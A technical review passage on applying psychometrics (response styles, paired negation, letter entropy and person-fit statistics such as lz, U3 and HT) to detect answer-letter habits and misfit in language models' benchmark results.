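The answer a model favors at the first token can differ from the one it writes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* cites a mismatch of over 60% on one set of subjective questions, where changes to the prompt affected the written answer less. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* points out that when a model reasons first, the probability of a letter at the first token doesn't measure the probability of the final answer. Reasoning also narrowed the gaps between answer positions in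 most of the models Li and colleagues tested. A fallback vector estimated without reasoning may therefore exaggerate the habit users encounter.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a method that places right-or-wrong scores and probabilities on the same ability scale, so it can include reasoning systems and services that don't report probabilities. The method assumes that both measures have the same expected value, and they warn that this may not hold if the probability comes from a first token and the score from a reasoned answer. It uses only the probability of the correct option, so it can't show which letter a model falls back on.

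An evaluator can record the final letters of reasoned answers and fit a nominal model to them. Using letters instead of probabilities may lose little predictive accuracy. In the prediction test, the plain nominal model predicted the chosen option correctly 66.98% of the time when fitted to single letters and 65.67% when fitted to probabilities.

### People and language models fall for different distractors

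Publishers of school tests often know which wrong answers students choose, but the evidence is against using those figures to decide whether a model gave a run of C answers because those options were tempting.

The most favorable results come from *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025), which compared Llama and Qwen models with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. The models' letter probabilities correlated modestly with the students' choices among wrong answers, at 0.28 to 0.37. The correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the study scored each option's text without showing the others.

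Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models and averaged each model's probabilities over four rotations of the answer options, which removes most of the effect of letter preferences. They also adjusted each model's confidence to match the students as closely as possible. Even so, almost no model matched the students' answers better than a baseline that divided the wrong answers evenly among the distractors. The few exceptions were very large models on the easiest set of English reading questions.

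Even when models are asked to imitate students, their most common wrong answer often differs from that of real students. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), the two matched on only 31% to 47% of mathematics items.

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 42 language models' answers to 793 English reading questions to estimate how well each question separates strong respondents from weak ones. Among questions written for the same level of English, these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.231 with the values measured on students. This result concerns whole questions, not single distractors, but it suggests that slopes fitted to students' answers would be a poor guide to language models.

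Students and language models can answer the same item very differently. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question that 87% of students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its runs because of how the question had been translated. Someone who saw only the repeated letter might suspect a fallback, and the students' results would seem to confirm it, since few students chose that answer. Evaluators therefore need to use other language models' answers to estimate how likely models are to choose each option, and to read the items where one model keeps choosing the same wrong option.

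## Response styles borrowed from survey research

Opinion surveys have no answer key, so if someone agrees with every statement, a researcher can't check whether the person holds all those opinions or just tends to agree. Survey researchers call this kind of tendency a response style, and they have developed several ways to separate it from opinion. Some of these methods also work on tests with right answers. Researchers have also given surveys to language models and found answering habits that a benchmark score can hide.

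### Agreement, extremes, midpoints and carelessness

*Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) defines acquiescence as a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, and extreme responding as a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Midpoint responding is a tendency to choose the middle. It differs from simply avoiding the ends, because a person can avoid both the ends and the middle. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) estimated extreme and midpoint responding from 477 people's ratings of their own thinking habits. People who favored the middle had a strong tendency to avoid the ends, but the correlation was far from perfect.

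Careless responding means answering without paying attention to the items. A careless person may tick the same box for every item, repeat a pattern or answer at random. Meiser and colleagues note that carelessness depends on how much is at stake and how demanding the questionnaire is, whereas midpoint and extreme responding are closely tied to the rating scale. When Model C can't solve an item, its answer doesn't depend on the content, as in careless responding, but it also always favors the same answer, as in a response style.

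### Separating a style from an opinion

The oldest method is to ask about the same thing in opposite directions. A personality questionnaire might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first statement and disagree with the other, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as an equation:

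answer = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait or opinion, and *b* is the bias toward one end. *k* is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. Reversing an item changes the direction of the trait's effect but not of the bias. If *F* is the respondent's average answer to ordinary items and *R* the average answer to reversed ones, then

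θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1.

Reversed items don't reveal extreme responding, because a person who strongly agrees with a statement and strongly disagrees with its opposite may just have a strong opinion. Researchers therefore count extreme answers across items on unrelated subjects. Someone could easily have strong views about taxes, but extreme answers about taxes, gardening and punctuality are more likely to reflect a habit of choosing the ends of the scale.

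Statistical models can estimate opinion and response style together. A common one extends Bock's nominal model with an ability-like number for each style. The analyst decides in advance which categories each style makes more likely. For a six-point scale, Meiser and colleagues weight the categories 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 for extreme responding and 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 for midpoint responding. A respondent with a strong extreme style is then more likely to choose either end of the scale on every item.

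### A small response tree

A response tree divides one answer into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Schoenmakers and colleagues use a tree for a four-point scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". At the top node, the respondent agrees or disagrees. A node on each branch then determines whether the answer is strong or moderate. With θ for opinion, η for extreme style and simple invented values for the item, the node probabilities are

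P(agree) = σ(θ)

P(strong, given agreement) = σ(θ + η − 2)

P(strong, given disagreement) = σ(η − θ − 1)

For a respondent with an opinion of 1 and no extreme style, these probabilities are 73%, 27% and 12%. The chance of "strongly agree" is therefore 0.73 × 0.27, or 20%. An extreme style of 2 raises the last two to 73% and 50% but leaves the first unchanged. The table compares this with a nominal model that gives the same probabilities when there is no style.

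| Answer | No extreme style | Style of 2, tree | Style of 2, nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 3.2% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Disagree | 23.7% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Agree | 53.4% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Strongly agree | 19.7% | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| Agree or strongly agree | 73.1% | 73.1% | 80.7% |

In the tree, extreme style affects only how strongly people express their view, so the share who agree stays the same. In the nominal model, the style multiplies the odds of both end categories by the same factor. This respondent was six times as likely to agree strongly as to disagree strongly, so most of the increase goes to "strongly agree" and total agreement rises. The ratio stays at six to one in the nominal model but falls to four to one in the tree.

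The choice between the tree model and the nominal model can change a study's conclusion. Schoenmakers and colleagues compared how students in Costa Rica and Malaysia rated their own work ethic in mathematics. Without any correction for style, the Malaysian average was 0.36 standard deviations lower. The tree model reduced the difference to 0.15, and the nominal model reduced it to 0.03, which was not significant. In simulations, each model recovered the true averages from data it had generated. When the groups differed in extreme response style, the tree model corrected too little on data from the nominal model, and the nominal model corrected too much on data from the tree model.

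An evaluator of language models faces a similar choice. A constant preference for C works like a style in the nominal model, because it raises the odds of C on every item. Model C is more like a tree. The top node separates items it can answer from items it can't, and its preference for C applies only to items it can't answer. In the survey tree, an answer of "strongly agree" shows which branch the respondent took, but Model C can answer C on either branch, so the evaluator can't tell from the answer which one it took.

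### Early surveys of language models

In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers subjects such as income, education and health insurance. The largest models were GPT-3 and GPT-4. The researchers presented the options in many orders and measured each model's preference for the answer labelled "A":

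A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1/(number of options)

A model that always answers A would have a bias score of 0.5 on a question with two options and 0.75 on one with four. All the models showed a substantial bias. Those with a few billion parameters or fewer often came close to always giving the same letter, and chat training made little difference. Moving the label "A" to other places in the list did not remove the preference, so it was at least partly for the letter itself.

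Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each answer's probability over the different orders. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every question. Most people in the census data, for instance, had not given birth in the past year, but the models' adjusted answers hardly reflected this. Chat models varied more between questions, though their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Earlier researchers had asked which social groups a model's answers resembled, and these were generally the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread.

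A model that always answers A produces the same even split as one that guesses evenly, as long as each option appears at A equally often. Averaging over orders therefore makes Model C and Model U look the same on items they can't answer. To measure the habit, an evaluator has to record which letter the model chose in each order, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for A-bias.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react to the wording of a survey as people do. Their 2,578 pairs of questions covered five known human biases, including acquiescence, and three kinds of misspelling. In one acquiescence pair, the original question asked whether the United States had become more united or more divided, and the changed version began "Wouldn't you agree" that it was more united. None of the nine Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models matched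 people on all five biases. Every model also changed its answers significantly when the researchers added typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. The Llama 2 chat models reacted less than the base versions to the wording changes but more to the misspellings.

Without the misspelled questions, the researchers could have mistaken general sensitivity to the prompt for acquiescence. An evaluator who rewords benchmark questions needs the same kind of control, such as a paraphrase that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

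### Two audits of models as survey respondents

Two studies from 2026 measured response styles in much newer models. In August, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (*Plausible but Not Valid*) asked 37 models to answer a 68-item workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees, giving the models eleven facts about each employee, such as age, education and position. They measured acquiescence on two questionnaires that mixed ordinary and reversed items, so that opinions would largely cancel out.

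The models agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average, with a range from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. They differed more from people in how they used the scale. They chose the ends of the scale less often than people did, by 22 percentage points, and the midpoint more often, by 17 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the full range. A typical person's answers varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 1.19 scale points, compared with 0.79 for the models' imitations.

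*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) extended the audit to 47 ordinary language models and 14 decision models, which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. People chose an end of the scale for 27% of their answers and the midpoint for 21%. The median figures for the ordinary models were 3% and 38%.

This preference for the midpoint may itself be a fallback. The eleven facts are of little help in predicting a particular employee's answer. A regression using them improved on predicting other employees' answer frequencies by only 1.0%. A model that has to give one rating without knowing the answer can limit its possible error by choosing the middle. For the decision models, the scoring adds to the effect because by default the audit rounds the probability-weighted average of the ratings. A decision model that gave half its probability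 to 1 and half to 5 would be recorded as answering 3.

### Agreeing, or missing the reversal

Average agreement can also be misleading. The October audit reports ordinary and reversed items separately. The table shows how much more each model agreed than people did, in human standard deviations. In the rows for single models, the last column is the average of the two before it, while the first row gives a separate median for each column.

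| Model | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Acquiescence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 47 ordinary models | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing its answers | −0.66 | +1.71 | +0.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | +0.78 | +2.18 | +1.48 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 | +1.57 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 |

Only Solar Decide Flash appears to have a general tendency to agree, known as acquiescence. Kev 4B agreed with ordinary items about as much as people did, and almost all of its excess agreement came from reversed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that this pattern fits misreading of reversed and negated statements better than acquiescence. The clearest example is Microsoft-Decision-1, which gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average rating of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for people, and answered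 most such statements as if they were worded positively.

The result in the first row of the table could also come from a model that stays near the middle of the scale. People tend to agree with the ordinary items in these questionnaires and disagree with the reversed ones, so such a model will seem to agree less than people do with ordinary items and more with reversed ones, even if it reads every item correctly.

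GPT-6 Luna's two rows show that the index also depends on the answer format. However, the prompts and the services used to reach the model also differed, and the researchers could not confirm that both versions used the same weights.

### Personality scores that are mostly bias

Meyer and colleagues applied their equation to 56 models, treating each as one respondent. They used a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. People who agreed more with ordinary items tended to agree less with reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that gave high ratings to one kind of item tended to give them to the other too. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Without those five, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

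If ρ is this correlation, the equation implies that bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. The shares were 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. These figures describe differences between models, not single answers. If all 56 models had exactly the same personality, bias would account for 100% of their differences, however small the bias was. But the models' bias was also large in absolute terms. Its size, averaged over personality and risk measures, was 0.48 for models with downloadable weights and 0.23 for ten proprietary models (including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4), compared with 0.09 for the average person.

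Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. The August audit's average acquiescence of +0.24 also combines models that lean in opposite directions.

Meyer and colleagues also tested choices between gambles, which are closer to a multiple-choice benchmark. The riskier gamble was option A in some problems and option B in others, so a respondent who likes risk should switch letters, while one who prefers a letter should not. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers looked consistent when nearly all items were scored in the same direction and inconsistent when the directions were balanced. The correlation between a measure's share of reversed items and its apparent consistency was −0.95. A benchmark in which one letter is correct more often than the others has the same flaw, because knowledge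 and a habit of choosing that letter then often lead to the same answer.

The two 2026 projects' findings on negation seem to conflict. When Meyer and colleagues kept only reversed items without a negation, the correlations changed by at most 0.08. This rules out the word "not" as the main cause in their models, but it leaves open a broader failure to detect that an item is reversed. Microsoft-Decision-1 got the direction of "I usually resist new ideas" wrong, even though the English version contains no negation. A model that doesn't detect the reversal will rate reversed and unreversed items alike, and the equation will count this as bias.

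The August audit also measured how answers varied among the employees that each model imitated, and it found a negative correlation between ordinary and reversed items for all 31 models it checked. A bias that stays the same for every imitated employee can't affect that correlation, so the result doesn't contradict the seemingly opposite finding by Meyer and colleagues. To find a model's habit, an evaluator has to compare the model's answers with those of other models or with a neutral baseline.

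### Pairing a statement with its negation

On a test with right answers, an evaluator can pair each yes/no statement with its exact negation, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both has got one wrong. The negation must be exact because two conflicting statements can both be false. For example, a model that answers no to both "All swans are white" and "No swans are white" is right both times.

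Each of the 200 pairs in the invented test below has a plain statement and the same statement with "not" added. The plain statement is true in half of the pairs. Three models judge the same 80 pairs correctly and differ on the other 120. On those, the first answers yes to every statement, the second guesses, and the third judges the plain statement correctly but gives the same answer to the one with "not".

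| | Falls back on yes | Guesses evenly | Overlooks "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 400 statements | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of answers that are yes | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairs with the same answer twice | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Yes twice, plain statement true | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Yes twice, plain statement false | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| No twice, plain statement true | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| No twice, plain statement false | 0 | 15 | 60 |

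(The counts for the guessing model are averages.)

All three models have the same accuracy and a Youden's *J* of 0.40. The number of pairs with the same answer twice distinguishes the guesser from the other two. To tell a habit of saying yes from overlooking "not", the evaluator has to split the pairs by whether the plain statement is true. The model with the habit says yes twice in both groups, while the one that overlooks "not" says yes twice when the plain statement is true and no twice when it is false.

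If the evaluator had built every pair from a true fact, which is the easiest way to write them, those two models would have given identical answers. Both would have answered yes 80% of the time, and the model that overlooks "not" would have seemed to have a strong tendency to agree.

Meyer and colleagues' formula for bias also works here. With yes scored as 1 and no as 0, the bias is

*b* = (share of pairs answered yes twice − share answered no twice)/2

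This equals the overall share of yes answers minus one half, which is 0.30 for the model that falls back on yes and zero for the other two. The formula for the trait gives half of *J* as the distance from the midpoint, so on a test with right answers the "trait" is the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

If the prompt lists yes as option A and no as option B, an apparent habit of saying yes could instead be a habit of answering A. The evaluator can tell the two apart by swapping the options in half of the pairs. Meyer and colleagues suggest similarly reversing the answer scale on half the items in personality scales, but they have not tested this.

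Negation works less well for questions with more than two options, because the negated question usually has a different number of correct answers. If one of four options is a mammal, for example, "Which of these is not a mammal?" has three correct answers. For such questions, rotating the options serves the same purpose as reversing an item, since it changes which letter a knowledgeable model should choose.

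### The entropy of the chosen letters

Entropy summarises how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers at letter *i*,

entropy = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

With four letters, entropy runs from 0 bits, when every answer has the same letter, to 2 bits, when the letters are equally common. On the 400-item test, Model C picks C for 70% of its answers and each other letter for 10%, which gives 1.36 bits. Model U's expected share for each letter is 25%, which gives 2 bits, and chance typically lowers its measured entropy by less than 0.01 bits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum, which makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. This gives 0.68 for Model C and 1 for Model U.

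The entropy of the answer key belongs beside these figures, because a model that got everything right would also have an entropy of 1.36 bits if 70% of the correct answers were at C and 10% at each other letter. A high entropy can also hide a weak habit. A model that picked C for 30% of its guesses and split the rest evenly would have an entropy of 1.991 bits, about the same as Model U's after the effect of chance. Two models that favor different letters can also have the same entropy. Reporting the four letter counts would show which letter each model favors and take hardly more space.

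An evaluator can also calculate entropy for each item, from repeated answers or from the model's letter probabilities. Low entropy on an item doesn't show that the model knows the answer, since Model C repeats the same letter when it guesses.

Letter counts also can't show how often a model falls back. The problem is familiar from work on careless respondents. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, describes survey data as a mixture:

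observed answers = (1 − ε) × attentive answers + ε × careless answers

Here ε is the careless share, and the careless answers can have any distribution. Kim notes that both ε and this distribution are difficult to identify from the data. For a language model, ε would be the share of items on which it falls back, and the careless distribution would be its fallback distribution. Suppose the answers it knows are spread evenly over the letters. Model C's counts are then consistent with falling back on 60% of items and always picking C, but they are equally consistent with falling back on 80% and picking C on 81% of those. Model U's counts are compatible with any fallback share from 0 to 100%, because evenly spread guesses produce the same counts as evenly spread known answers.

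### Methods that assume someone filling in a form

*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) examines 14 indirect signs of carelessness in questionnaires. Some carry over well to language model benchmarks. Two compare a person's answers to pairs of items with similar or opposite meanings, which is the idea behind paired negation. Others measure person fit, including counts of Guttman errors. Signs based on response time or the length of a run of identical answers carry over less well, because they depend on how people fill in a form.

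The longest run of identical answers is useful in a questionnaire because ticking the same column saves effort. A language model saves nothing by repeating a letter, and evaluators usually ask each benchmark question in a separate prompt. If the 400-item test were in random order, Model C's longest run of one letter would be about 14 and Model U's about 5. If the file listed the 240 unknown items together, Model C's run would be at least 240, even though its answers were the same. When each question has its own prompt, the run therefore adds no evidence of a habit beyond the items and the letters chosen for them.

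Response time in surveys has no direct counterpart in language models. People who rush through a survey spend less time reading, but the time a language model takes depends on the hardware, how busy the service is and how much text the model writes. The length of its written reasoning is a closer equivalent, but a model that answers with a single letter writes the same amount whether or not it can solve the question. Fatigue also has no counterpart when every question starts a new prompt.

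Midpoint and extreme responding can occur only on an ordered scale, such as when a model grades essays from 1 to 10 or rates company replies from −2 to +2. The letters in an ordinary multiple-choice question don't rank the answers from low to high, so a preference for the middle of the list is only a position bias, and the survey tree's division into agreement and strength doesn't apply.

A benchmark is more like a questionnaire when one prompt contains many questions. In the August audit, the ordinary models answered all 68 items in one reply, so each answer could depend on the ones before it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest, without having tested it, that a model may choose a rating early on and reuse it for similarly worded items. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the same questions in several random orders. If the answers depend only on the questions, runs of the same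 answer should be no longer in the order the model saw than after the evaluator shuffles the recorded answers. Longer runs would suggest that the model tends to repeat its previous answer, an effect that asking each question in a separate prompt would remove.

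## Person-fit statistics

A pupil who misses the easiest questions on a test and solves the hardest probably didn't answer from knowledge alone. The pupil may have guessed, copied from a neighbour or filled in the wrong line of the answer sheet. Person-fit statistics measure how well one respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers matches what a statistical model predicts at that level of ability. An evaluator can calculate them from a published response matrix without rerunning the language models. The statistics can detect a habit that affects easy and hard items alike. A fallback, which a model uses only on items it can't answer, is harder to detect because many errors and a few lucky hits are normal on those items.

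### A ten-item example

A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the respondent got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. The table lists ten items from easiest to hardest, with a fitted model's estimate of one respondent's chance of getting each right. The chances add up to 5 and the respondent got 5 items right, so the total score is what the model predicts.

| Item | Chance of a right answer | Result | Easier items missed | Log of the result's probability |
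|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Right | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 90% | Wrong | | −2.30 |
| 3 | 80% | Right | 1 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 70% | Right | 1 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 60% | Wrong | | −0.92 |
| 6 | 40% | Right | 2 | −0.92 |
| 7 | 30% | Wrong | | −0.36 |
| 8 | 20% | Wrong | | −0.22 |
| 9 | 10% | Wrong | | −0.11 |
| 10 | 5% | Right | 5 | −3.00 |
| Total | | 5 right | 9 | −8.45 |

For each right answer, the fourth column counts the easier items the respondent missed. The counts add up to 9, which is the number of Guttman errors. With *r* right answers among *n* items, the number of errors can't exceed *r*(*n* − *r*), which is 25 here, so the normed count is 9/25, or 0.36.

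The count ignores how far apart two items are in difficulty. The standardized log-likelihood, lz, takes this into account by using the probability of each result. The last column adds up to the log-likelihood, *l*<sub>0</sub>, and lz compares it with the value expected from a respondent who fits the model:

lz = (*l*<sub>0</sub> − E)/√V

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P/(1 − P))]<sup>2</sup>

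For these ten items E is −4.62 and √V is 1.64, so lz is (−8.45 + 4.62)/1.64, or −2.34. Low values indicate misfit, and the usual cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is −1.645, so lz flags this respondent. The misfit comes from items 2 and 10. If the respondent had answered item 2 correctly and item 10 incorrectly, the total would still be 5, but there would be one Guttman error and lz would be +0.80.

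An lz value doesn't identify the cause of a misfit. *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a guide from the maker of the Winsteps software, lists typical answer patterns with their outfit, a related measure of how unexpected the answers are that averages 1 when the data fit. A pattern with one careless slip on the easiest item has an outfit of 3.8, and so does one with a single lucky guess on the hardest.

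Answers can also be too orderly. If the respondent had passed the five easiest items and failed the rest, lz would be +1.29, and an evaluator looking only for low values would miss this pattern. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had gpt-oss-120b answer a survey of digital skills as 1,300 invented Koreans. Under a model fitted to real people's answers, the answers to 12 of the 14 items were more predictable than expected.

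### U3, HT and the corrected lz

To calculate lz, an evaluator needs fitted item curves. Two other statistics use only the answers of the rest of the group. U3 adds up the log odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), of the items a respondent passed, where π is the share of the group that passed the item. If *W* is this sum, then

U3 = (*W*<sub>max</sub> − *W*)/(*W*<sub>max</sub> − *W*<sub>min</sub>)

where the maximum and minimum are taken over all patterns with the same total score. U3 is 0 for a perfectly ordered row and 1 for a completely reversed one. If the chances in the table were also the shares of the group that passed, *W* would be 1.83, its limits would be 7.78 and −7.78, and U3 would be 0.38.

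HT measures how closely a respondent's successes and failures match everyone else's. It is the covariance between the respondent's scores and the rest of the group's item totals, divided by the largest covariance possible if there were no Guttman errors. According to Linacre's *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, HT is close to zero for random answers. Linacre quotes a published cut-off of 0.22, below which a respondent counts as aberrant, but suggests using simulation to find the right value for each dataset.

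The cut-off for lz assumes that lz follows a standard normal distribution. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) point out in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that this is true only if the evaluator knows the respondent's true ability and the test is infinitely long. In practice the evaluator estimates ability from the same answers, which fits the estimate to those answers and makes lz vary less than the cut-off assumes. A short test also skews the distribution of lz toward low values.

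The corrected statistic, lz*, accounts for error in the estimated ability. The numerator of lz is Σ *w*(*x* − P), where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight *w* is ln(P/(1 − P)). Snijders (2001) adjusted each weight so that a small error in the ability estimate no longer changes the expected sum. Under the 1PL, this means subtracting a constant from every weight. In the ten-item example, the constant is zero because the easy and hard items mirror each other, so lz* is also −2.34. But on a long test with only items like the first five, the uncorrected lz would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 instead of 1, and the usual cut-off would miss most aberrant respondents. Gorney and colleagues combined this correction with others for short tests, and the new versions kept false alarms under control in their simulations.

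### Which patterns the statistics detect

In the best-known comparison, Karabatsos (2003) tested 36 person-fit statistics on simulated right-or-wrong data. The simulations covered five kinds of aberrant answering, four shares of aberrant respondents and three test lengths. Beck, Albano and Smith (2019), in *Person-Fit as an Index of Inattentive Responding*, report that HT was the most accurate overall and U3 was especially good at detecting random answers. The lz statistic and Guttman counts were acceptable but no better than HT and U3. Detection became harder for all the statistics as the share of aberrant respondents grew.

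That ranking depends on how accuracy is measured and on test length. Sinharay (2017), in *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?*, revisited the simulations by Karabatsos, who had pooled the simulated datasets before measuring accuracy. Statistics like HT and U3 do less well when each dataset is evaluated separately. In *Adjusted Rasch person fit statistics*, HT clearly outperformed four statistics that rely on a fitted model when tests had 20 or 30 items, but not when they had 10.

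Person-fit statistics perform worse on real respondents than in simulations. Beck and colleagues used a 34-item survey about mathematics that 1,368 students answered in one round and 3,831 in another. One extra item told students which answer to choose, and the researchers treated those who chose another as inattentive. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve, the chance that a statistic ranks a random inattentive student as more suspicious than a random attentive one. It was 0.66 for HT, about 0.60 for lz and 0.51 for U3, where chance is 0.50. The instructed item is an imperfect standard, since a student answering at random would pass it one time in five, and survey answers are less clearly ordered by difficulty than test answers. Even so, the gap between simulated and real performance is a reason for caution with language models, which nobody has simulated in this way.

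The difficulty of the test matters as much as the choice of statistic. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, simulated a 121-item test and altered 18 of each respondent's answers, chosen without regard to difficulty. They either made all 18 correct, as if the respondent had cheated, or replaced them with guesses that were right 20% of the time. The table shows the percentage of altered response patterns that lz flagged when it also flagged about 5% of unaltered ones.

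| 18 answers replaced by | Ability | Difficulties from −2.7 to 2.7 | From −2.7 to 0 | From −2.7 to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | −2.5 | 95.2 | 77.4 | 1.5 |
| Right answers | −1 | 52.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Right answers | 0 | 20.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Guesses | 0 | 83.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Guesses | 1 | 99.3 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| Guesses | 2 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 5.7 |

The last three rows most closely resemble a language model with a fixed answering habit. If an able model ignored the question on 18 random items and guessed among five options, lz would almost certainly flag it on a test with a wide range of difficulty, but would miss it on a test of only very easy items. In some cells the detection rate falls below the false-alarm rate, because turning wrong answers on easy items into right ones makes the response pattern look more orderly.

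Aberrant answers are also harder to detect when items are easier to guess, because a right answer on a very hard item is then less surprising. lz flagged a respondent of average ability with 18 answers changed to correct ones 47.1% of the time when the average guessing floor was 0.10, and 12.9% of the time when it was 0.25. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* adds that person-fit statistics are generally more sensitive to cheating by weak respondents than to unlucky guesses.

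### Seventy-one models on medical questions

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied person fit to language models. They drew 1,100 multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks, 100 for each of 11 topics, and gave them to 71 models, ranging from GPT-5 to models with a few billion parameters. They then removed questions that had little in common with the rest of their topic, which left 645, and fitted a separate 2PL, which has no guessing floor, to each topic. These 2PLs predicted 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

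The researchers sorted the questions into tiers from extremely easy to extremely hard and checked whether each model's accuracy fell steadily from tier to tier. Mistral 7B's accuracy did, from 73.1% on the easiest tier to 2.6% on the hardest. Accuracy did not fall steadily for four of the 15 weakest models. A 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, for example, scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. Strong models could also break the pattern. OpenAI's Codex Mini, third in the overall ranking, scored 88.5% on the extremely easy questions and 98.1% on the easy ones.

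Luo and colleagues also calculated Zh, which is essentially the same as lz, for every combination of model and topic. Zh varied more among weak models and was more often very low. Some combinations fell below the cut-off of −1.96 at every level of ability. When a weak model correctly answered at least three questions in a topic that fewer than 20% of models got right, its Zh for that topic was usually below the cut-off.

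The paper calls models whose accuracy doesn't fall steadily as questions get harder "difficulty-insensitive" and suggests that they respond to a question's familiar surface features instead of its content. It says the cause for any particular model remains open, but elsewhere it treats sensitivity to surface format as established and recommends changing the prompts and testing such models for robustness before using them in medicine.

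### Simpler explanations for the medical results

Much of this could happen even if the models were not sensitive to surface format. The label covers 35 of the 71 models, and for five of these the rise rounds to 0.0 percentage points. Among the 15 weakest models, four had a measurable rise, of between 1.3 and 4.1 points from one tier to the next.

Chance could easily produce rises that small. If the 645 questions were spread evenly over five tiers, each tier would have 129, and the standard error of CodeLlama's 4.1-point rise would be about 4 points. The other three models' scores rose from the hard tier to the extremely hard one. A model that can answer almost nothing in either tier has about an even chance of scoring higher in the second, so about seven of 15 such models would show a rise by luck.

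The rises among stronger models are harder to attribute to luck. In 20 of the 35 models, including Codex Mini, the only rise was from the extremely easy tier to the easy one. Because so many models share this rise, the questions may be the cause. If the tiers follow the 2PL's difficulties, even a model that fits the 2PL perfectly can show such a rise. For example, suppose one item has a difficulty of −2 and a low discrimination of 0.55, and another has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 2 has a 90% chance of success on the first, supposedly easier item and a 99% chance on the second.

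The 2PL has no guessing floor, and successful guesses could explain many of the unexpected correct answers to hard questions. If a topic has ten very hard questions and the 2PL gives a weak model a 1% chance on each, the model should get three or more right in about one in 9,000 such topics. If its guesses succeed 15% of the time, it will get three or more right in 18% of them. Each correct answer to a hard question also lowers Zh sharply, whatever its cause, so the link between the two is nearly automatic and gives little evidence of why the model answered correctly.

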